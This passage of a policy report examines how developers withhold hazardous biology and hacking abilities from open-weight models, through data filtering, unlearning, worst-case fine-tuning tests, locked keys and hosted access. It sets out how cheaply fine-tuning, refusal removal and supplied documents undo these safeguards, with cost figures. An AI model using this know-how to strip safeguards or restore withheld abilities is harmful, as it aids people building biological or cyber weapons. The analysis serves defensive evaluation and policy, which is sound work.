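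The two halves of that inference are in tension, since a downloader can also continue training from the same filtered weights. The developer's advantages are more computing power and the withheld text, already collected and labelled. If the text is easy to find elsewhere, a procedure that saves the developer money will also save the downloader money.

### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

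O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens, or two passes through the WMDP collection of 24,453 hazardous-biology papers. This favours the attacker, because the test questions were drawn from those papers. Every model's score rose, but after 10,000 steps the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model's starting score. A model protected by circuit breaking (representation rerouting) returned to that starting score after a little training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

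Most earlier defences failed within a few hundred steps, so this is more than a tenfold improvement. EleutherAI calls it resistance rather than robustness, since nobody expects filtering to withstand unlimited good data. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test. A more capable model might learn faster from the same papers.

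Filtering's advantage over unlearning was much smaller in Rathi and Radford's tests, which counted the medical text needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Shilov and colleagues, using biology articles and a smaller model, had found a factor of about seven between RMU and document filtering. All three teams found filtering better than unlearning, but they used different subjects, filters and measures of recovery, so no single multiple describes how much better it is.

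A developer may get even better results by training the model against the subject as well as leaving it out of the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text, interspersed with steps of gradient ascent that adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical articles as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raised the loss on the text they wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved in larger models. Independent tests of this November 2026 result will be important.

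Teaching the model falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology and mixed them into the last stage of training. This may have made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts, but they often scored higher on WMDP than with filtering alone. The team suspects that even false biology taught the models enough vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the test.

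### Protein models that never saw a virus

Some developers already filter the training data of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. However, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind on only 1.4% of biological models that are not large language models.

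The AI Security Institute and several partners tested how well this works by training protein models on data with and without viruses (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The models used the design of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids, and had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 315 billion tokens from nearly 50 million sequences.

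The exclusions nest inside one another, so each filter removes everything that the narrower ones do.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

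The team trained a model for every combination of size and filter, except that at 3 billion parameters they used only the two widest filters.

Filtering reduced the models' ability mainly on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it changed their loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size. On viral proteins at 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102 and the widest by 0.161. The larger increase typically makes the correct amino acid about 15% less likely. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect, though the benefit of a wider filter grew with model size.

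Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much they would change a protein's function, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest size, the correlation on viral proteins, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. Both improved equally on other proteins. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch, by 2.8 percentage points at the largest size.

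The effect was uneven across virus families, which the averages hide. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. For the influenza family, the correlation on mutations fell by only 0.018. Filtering can only remove what the unfiltered model would have learned, and ESM-2 was never very good at most viruses.

### The price of recovery

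Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered at predicting hidden amino acids, and average performance on mutations also recovered.

They converted compute into money as follows. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, and they assumed that training would use 34% of that. One processor then does about 1.21 exaFLOPs (1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations) in an hour. The largest model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs:

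14 / 1.21 ≈ 12 hours

24 / 1.21 ≈ 20 hours.

At $4 an hour, that is $47 to $79, calculated from the unrounded hours. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Compute to recover | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.2–0.4 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 12–20 | $47–79 |

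Restoring the skill for the slowest group to recover, mainly viruses that infect bacteria, cost less than 15 cents for each of the two smallest models. The skill returned sooner for proteins from listed dangerous pathogens, at a cost of about $4 to $6 in a model with 650 million parameters.

The upward trend in compute is weaker than it looks, though Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. A 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as a 650-million-parameter one. Dividing this out shows that the two largest models needed similar amounts of data (3,000 to 5,000 training steps for one and 3,500 to 4,000 for the other). The larger model may have needed more compute only because all training takes more compute at that size, including the original training.

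Recovery looked like learning rather than unlocking. If viral proteins are about as long as others, the unfiltered model had read about 2.8 billion tokens of them, and the largest filtered model caught up after roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion. A password-locked model needs only a handful of examples to recover its hidden skill. The protein filter had worked as intended, but the missing knowledge was still practical to train back in.

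Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the skill. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. But an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed much better, so the filter did have an effect.

There is less evidence on released models. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses and improved some abilities its developers had tried to limit. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without its filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

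### Strongest safeguard, small bill

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The four fine-tuning runs took roughly 17 hours on two H200 processors, so one run takes about ten processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. They describe this as reversing the safeguard for less than $100. But $50 is the cost of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and the filtered models were still behind after it. A full reversal would cost more, though even ten such runs would cost only $500.

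Both descriptions of filtering are therefore right. It can multiply the work of recovering a skill by ten or more, which no method applied after training has matched reliably. But Che and colleagues undid most unlearning with 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning, which is so little work that even a large multiple of it is small, as O'Brien and colleagues concede. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the code, hardware and expertise to run thousands.

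Maiwald and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that an adversary might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus considerable expert time. That estimate may be too high for this subject, because the papers in the collection came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and an adversary would not need to write test questions. It may be too low for knowledge that experts have never written down in one place. Their estimates leave out protein data, which costs close to nothing because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

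In the protein study, filtering out only some viral families lowered performance mainly on those families, and the models did not readily make up the loss using data on related viruses. Keeping newly collected sequences of a dangerous family out of public databases might therefore limit a model's ability with that family, even if the model's weights are open.

An adversary may also lack skill, but skill is becoming easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them, and that language models can now help people remove such safeguards from biological models. Someone who could not have set up a fine-tuning run two years ago may now be able to have an agent do it.

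### Documents supplied at run time

A downloader may not need to fine-tune the model if they can put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it.

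Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. But every defence the team tested failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the danger is limited because anyone who can find the right document could read it without a model. This argument is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers, reconcile them and explain the result to someone who lacks the expertise to follow them. Their test covers only the easy case, in which the right abstract is already in the prompt.

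The same weakness gives developers another way to make a full model. They could give authorised users the filtered model and a private library of documents, without a second round of training. O'Brien and colleagues propose this for hosted models. It would also work with open weights, provided the library held material that a downloader could not collect independently.

### Abilities a model could work out for itself

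Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has done badly with general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text without toxic material were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, probably because being rude or compliant takes no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking as an unresolved case because it overlaps with defence.

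A capable model might also rebuild a missing ability from the data that remains after filtering. Older models already learned things their developers didn't mean to include. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English pages. They warn that although filtering becomes more effective as models grow, this trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. The largest language models in these filtering experiments have 6.9 billion parameters, far too few to show whether it will.

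Some abilities may survive filtering better than others. In the protein study's two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than to predictions of how it affects the virus's fitness. Stability depends largely on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn it from other organisms, while fitness depends more on the particular virus. By the same reasoning, a language model could probably reconstruct mathematics or a standard programming technique much more easily than the measured result of an experiment missing from its training data.

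*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests the idea more directly by making models unlearn well-known algorithms and then giving them many attempts to reinvent them. However, a model that succeeds may only be recalling what unlearning failed to remove. Testing models that were never trained on text about the algorithms would rule this out, but it would require a new pretraining run.

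## How developers test and release open-weight models

No developer appears to have released a production model that relies on a secret configuration or has had modules or experts removed. McGill-NLP's tiered models are small research releases, Anthropic has not used GRAM in a production model, and the Shanghai team tested REX only on models that anyone could already download. So far, companies that want to withhold a dangerous ability have left material out of the training data and added refusals, which anyone who downloads the model can remove. They then need a way to judge whether the model is safe to release.

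### Worst-case fine-tuning

Developers have often estimated the danger of an open release by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released model, which a determined attacker will change. To simulate such an attacker, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, before its release in August 2025. They trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, then compared the results with models that people could already use.

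OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. Few academic tests assume an attacker this well equipped. The longest attack on EleutherAI's filtered models, for instance, cost only about $50.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests.

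For biology, they also trained the model to search the web as it worked. The training material included public question sets, OpenAI's own specialist data, and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. WMDP was one of the question sets, so it was no longer a fair test, and the team used four others. For one of these, experts with PhDs described procedures from their own laboratory work that were not available online, then asked what had gone wrong when someone performed a step incorrectly.

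For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

### The results for gpt-oss

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that papers tend to leave out), but lower on the other three tests. On a further set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

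Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than experts. Specialist training added less, and the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking had very little effect. The small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat, but the researchers estimate that solving three-quarters of the professional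 puzzles would take 367 tries at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but they would be easy to notice on a live system.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally slightly better than the others in biology. In the SecureBio tests, it was three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Since the team did not fine-tune the other models, the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do, which is safer than understating it.

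The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported the release.

The method is still good, but the comparison is outdated. All the models in it are from mid-2025 or earlier, and open models can now complete attacks on simulated networks.

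### What OpenAI left out of the training data

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data did not have those cuts. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology. The team concludes that the cuts brought no easy safety gain and that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

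The result provides little evidence about more thorough filtering. A model may still learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject. The comparison also tests only the halved datasets, not the filters inherited from GPT-4o.

OpenAI's worst-case test also left out continued pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which is the most important attack to test on a filtered model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might raise the model's abilities further. A developer that relies on filtering to withhold an ability should run this test before release. It should be fairly easy to set up, since the developer already has the removed documents.

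### Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in 2026. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

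Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with the dangerous tasks and performed about as well as existing open models. The outside testers also found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

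As Thinking Machines describes it, this fine-tuning corresponds only to the first part of OpenAI's procedure, training the model to comply. That shows what a model can do when it does not refuse, but not how much it could improve with specialist data and practice, which a well-funded attacker might try. Leaving out the specialist training may matter little for hacking, where OpenAI gained little from it, but is harder to excuse in biology. The company's post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparisons were.

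Thinking Machines does not claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from Inkling. It is interested in doing so by selecting pretraining data or through later training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". It considers biology a promising subject for this, but shares the filtering researchers' worry that a capable model might work out what was removed.

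### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting cyberattack material from its training before releasing it openly. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

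Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this later training grew. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company attributed some of the ability to security-related text in a general collection used midway through training, and some to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

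It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must find a way to run code of its choosing. It has three attempts at each task, with the software's usual defences on.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other open models on the same test.

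| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Companies rarely publish this kind of comparison for a large commercial model. Removing the material had a modest effect. The score rose by 48 points over K3, compared with the 57 points the new training would have added without the cuts, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. A model that solves 81% of such tasks still has the ability in any ordinary sense.

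The most likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so cuts to the later training stages could not affect what K3 had learned in pretraining.

The release does not clearly count as capability gating either. Moonshot could treat the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks as the full model and offer it to vetted security teams. Otherwise, the company has only made its model somewhat less capable.

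No outside group appears to have published a fine-tuning test of the weights. Such a test could train the released model on security tasks and measure how much data and computing it needs to reach 90.5%. The uncut version allows an unusually clean comparison because it shows what the same model would have scored with the material left in. The test would be expensive because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but a well-funded institute could probably afford it.

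### An outside test of Kimi

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack, as reported in Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

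| Network | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with standard protections, starting from inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | A similar but better protected network, starting from outside with one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

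With so few attempts, small differences between the models are not meaningful, but the scores are high enough to show that Moonshot did not remove Kimi's hacking ability. Each successful run cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it. For Mythos 5, AISI had to use a version with its safeguards switched off.

The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a real company that was watching for intruders. AISI also did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot's own test measured. Since nobody had fine-tuned the model, its scores are a minimum for what someone with the weights could achieve.

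### Absent, or already available

A developer can defend an open release by showing that a dangerous ability is absent, meaning that even a capable attacker who works hard on the weights cannot raise it to a dangerous level. The developer can instead argue that the release adds little risk because people can already download a similarly capable model. This is usually called the marginal-risk argument.

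OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against both a capability threshold and other available models. It stayed below the High threshold after fine-tuning and was only slightly ahead of other open models. Thinking Machines and Moonshot relied mainly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. According to Maier, Moonshot did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and pointed out that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is an odd comparison because a closed model stays under its developer's control, so the same ability could still add risk in downloadable weights. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

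The marginal-risk argument depends heavily on the baseline. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scores almost 48 points higher than K3 but no higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model. Without the cuts, it would have beaten DeepSeek's model by almost five points. The cuts therefore support Moonshot's marginal-risk case far more than they support the claim that the ability is absent.

As open models improve, it becomes easier to argue that a new release adds little risk beyond what is already available, but that argument provides less assurance. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each publish a model two points better at hacking than the best open model so far. Each can truthfully say that it added little, yet together they have raised the level by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. The models used for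 comparison also include some from companies that did little testing, so one careless release can make later ones look acceptable.

Open-weight models have quickly become better at hacking. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on preliminary hacking tests that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, ran in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, another hacking test. A model that was no better at hacking than existing open-weight models in late 2026 could therefore be far more dangerous than one that would have stood out a year earlier.

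Test scores can also leave out some of the risk a release adds. A model that is no better at hacking than its rivals may still increase misuse if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers more accessible because it is easy to customise or can handle images and sound. The company also accepts that it will have to change its approach as its models near the frontier. A developer whose model is clearly ahead of every open rival cannot argue that others have already released the same ability.

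Capability gating would be most useful to a developer whose model is ahead of other open models, because it could keep a new ability from spreading for a while. Leaving an ability out of one model achieves little if other open models already have it. In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has roughly held. Even gating that worked perfectly might therefore keep hacking ability out of open models for less than a year, until another company released a model without such gating. That could still be enough time to fix many of the security flaws that such a model would find.

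## Giving authorised users access, and what happens when a key leaks

A developer who withholds an ability from the public model still has to get it to authorised users. The developer can send them a key for the public weights, the missing module, or the full model, or can keep the full model on a server and check who uses it.

| Method | What the user holds | What one careless or dishonest user can expose | Can the developer withdraw access? |
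|---|---|---|---|
| TLM key | A list of swaps, from a few KiB to about half a MiB | The private skill in every copy of the public weights | No |
| Missing module or full model | Learned weights, from a few megabytes to the size of the whole model | The private skill, to anyone who gets the file | No |
| Hosted full model | A login | Use of the account until the developer notices, and any saved answers | Yes |

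Every extra user makes a leak more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each user has a 1% chance of leaking the key in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 users, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A shorter list of users would help, but fewer vaccine researchers and security teams would then have the ability that gating is meant to preserve for them.

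### A leaked key opens every copy

Suppose an employee of an approved laboratory pastes a TLM key into a public forum. The key file is small enough to spread in seconds, and anyone who already has the weights can apply it without training data or knowing how to fine-tune a model.

The developer cannot respond to a leak by changing the key. Pretraining builds the key into the model, so a new key means pretraining another model, and releasing the new weights would not affect copies of the old ones that people have already downloaded. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments need "careful key management" but do not say what that would involve.

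With several tiers, the damage depends on whose keys leak. A second-tier user holds the first two keys, so a leak from that user exposes two skills and leaves the third locked. It makes sense to put the most dangerous skill in the highest tier, where the fewest people hold the key.

A module leak is just as permanent as a key leak. The module is a larger file, and a hosting site might remove it before many people had copied it, but that would not delay a determined group for long. If the developer trained the module beside a frozen public model, however, it can still withhold future skills by training new modules for the same public weights. With a TLM, the developer cannot hide anything new in a tier whose key has leaked.

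### Could a key identify the person who leaked it?

El Feghali and colleagues describe one key per tier, so a leaked key would not identify the user who leaked it. A developer could probably give each user a different key with little extra work, because different keys can produce the same model. Suppose neurons A and B in layer 3 swap places with neurons C and D in layer 11. The key can pair A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C. Either way, each layer ends up with the same neurons.

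The smaller TLM has about 2,200 neuron swaps spread over 66 pairs of layers, or about 33 swaps per pair. The swaps for a single pair of layers can be listed in 33! equivalent orders, about 9 × 10³⁶, so every user could have a different list. A leaked key would then identify a user who carelessly lost the file, but a dishonest user could erase the mark by reordering the swaps before publishing the key.

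Modules have more room for a hidden mark. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that identify a model or a particular copy of it. Some methods teach the model an unusual behaviour, and others add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. A developer could mark each user's module differently, which would not work for a TLM's weights because everyone downloads the same file. Watermarks that are harder to notice tend to be easier to remove, and designers have not solved this problem.

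Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, tested a related method on a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it to give fixed answers to a set of secret questions, so that a model's owner could catch companies that host it without permission. Inspectors send the questions to public services, and a correct answer with no matching permission on record exposes the host. If a host hides a share α of its queries from the owner, n secret questions catch it with probability

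1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

Asking 30 questions gives a 96% chance of catching a host that hides a tenth of its queries. The model could hold about 1,000 secret questions with almost no loss of accuracy, and roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning.

If each authorised user's copy had its own secret questions, inspectors might be able to tell whose copy an illegal service was running. But this works only on services inspectors can reach, and someone misusing a leaked model at home would have no reason to offer a service.

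### Checking users on a server

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on the first such pair, released in June. When a Fable user asked about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. The underlying model keeps the whole ability, so this approach is safe only while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls.

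Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, lists three levels of access. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic email that predates these levels and that a customer posted online, approves one organisation for only the uses described in the application. Anthropic monitors those uses and can narrow or revoke the approval.

A developer can withdraw hosted access quickly. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers within days of launching them, to comply with a government order citing national security (Moon, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Both were back by 1 July. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026).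 If a key or module had leaked instead, Anthropic could not have suspended access or made the fix.

Legitimate users can lose access in the same way. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version during the suspension, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. An agency that held a key or a module could have kept working.

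### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines treats hosting as a way to learn whether publishing the weights would be safe. A release can begin with hosted use by a limited group, then widen to monitored public use. A further step is hosted fine-tuning through the company's Tinker service, where customers bring their own data and training methods but the weights stay on the server. Publishing the weights is the last step, and not every model has to reach it.

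Early access to a hosted model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available in the company's Claude Security product and would soon be available in partners' tools. Defenders can also build their own tools by fine-tuning a hosted model. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

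Hosted fine-tuning would be the most useful stage for capability gating. A developer could invite testers to try to recover the withheld ability while the developer can still fix the model or cancel the release. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer preparing for an open release would leave customers' training data unrestricted at this stage, to see more realistic misuse. They add that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. That second claim seems optimistic, since the developer could still identify those users, and a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

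Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop the process.

### Enforcing permission on the user's own machine

Some hospitals, banks and government agencies cannot send their data to an outside server. OML, which stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, is a design for models that people run themselves but that need the owner's permission for each use:

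1. The user's computer sends the owner h(x), a code derived from the input x.
2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key k to compute a permission token, p = σ(h(x), k), and sends it back.
3. The model gives a good answer only if the token matches the input.

The owner can withdraw access by refusing to issue tokens. If the code h(x) conceals the input, though, the owner can control who asks questions but not what they ask. To screen for dangerous requests, the owner would have to see the questions, and many users want to run the model locally to keep their questions private.

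The simplest version puts a check in front of an ordinary model, but anyone who can edit the software can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare ways of binding the check to the model's calculations.

| Method | Extra computation | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation, which makes the software hard to follow | Almost none | Attackers failing to untangle it |
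| Secure hardware, which decrypts the weights only after the check | Moderate | The chip's maker, and no leaks from the chip |
| Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers | 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Standard cryptographic assumptions |

With homomorphic encryption, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days. The owner would also have to decrypt every answer and could therefore read it. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

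Secure hardware is more promising. Cheng and colleagues ruled it out for large models because suitable graphics processors were not yet on sale. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reviews secure enclaves built into AI accelerators, so availability is becoming less of an obstacle. These enclaves are meant to protect data and weights from a cloud provider's staff and software. An attacker who owns the machine and can take it apart may be harder to stop.

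Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose putting only a few layers in secure hardware. An approved customer runs the model on its own premises and can fine-tune the remaining layers. To test this, the team simulated an attacker who knows the model's design and all the visible weights and can query the model. The attacker replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialised ones and trains the resulting model on 51,000 examples labelled with the original model's outputs.

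With only the last layer of Llama2-70B hidden, the copy reached 77.9% of the original's scores on average. With the first two layers hidden, it reached 21.9%, about the same as when every layer was hidden (22.8%). Those scores came mostly from tests where guessing earns points, and the copy could do almost no programming or mathematics. Early layers are a good choice to hide because an error there disturbs every later calculation. The hidden part is 1.25% of the parameters in the paper's text but 2.5% in its results, which fits two layers out of 80. Customers could still adapt the model nearly as well as if they had all the weights.

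This design depends on attackers being unable to read the secrets stored in the hardware, but Huang and colleagues themselves cite attacks that read model weights from processors and memory. In the test, the attacker also has to start the hidden layers from random numbers. If the developer had published a model with the same design, an attacker could start from its layers, which would probably make the copying much easier. The scheme protects the weights from theft but doesn't restrict what an approved customer does with the model.

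A developer could instead keep only the private part on its own server and have the user's computer run the rest. Casper and colleagues say attackers can easily reconstruct small private parts, at least in the small models that researchers have studied. The two machines must also exchange data for every token, and GRAM would require many exchanges per token because its modules sit in every layer.

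Cheng and colleagues also show that authorised answers gradually give a model away. Under idealised assumptions, someone who trains a copy on N authorised answers can bring its average squared error down to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

N ≥ C · ( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the family of models and C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The owner should therefore limit the number of answers, though the formula gives no practical limit without values for C and d. Hosted models have the same problem, because an approved user can save the full model's answers and fine-tune the public model on them.

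### Inspecting a locked ability

The argument for publishing a locked ability is that everyone gets the same complete file and the developer maintains only one model. Thinking Machines values open weights in general for a similar reason, since they let outsiders inspect and revise the choices made in training.

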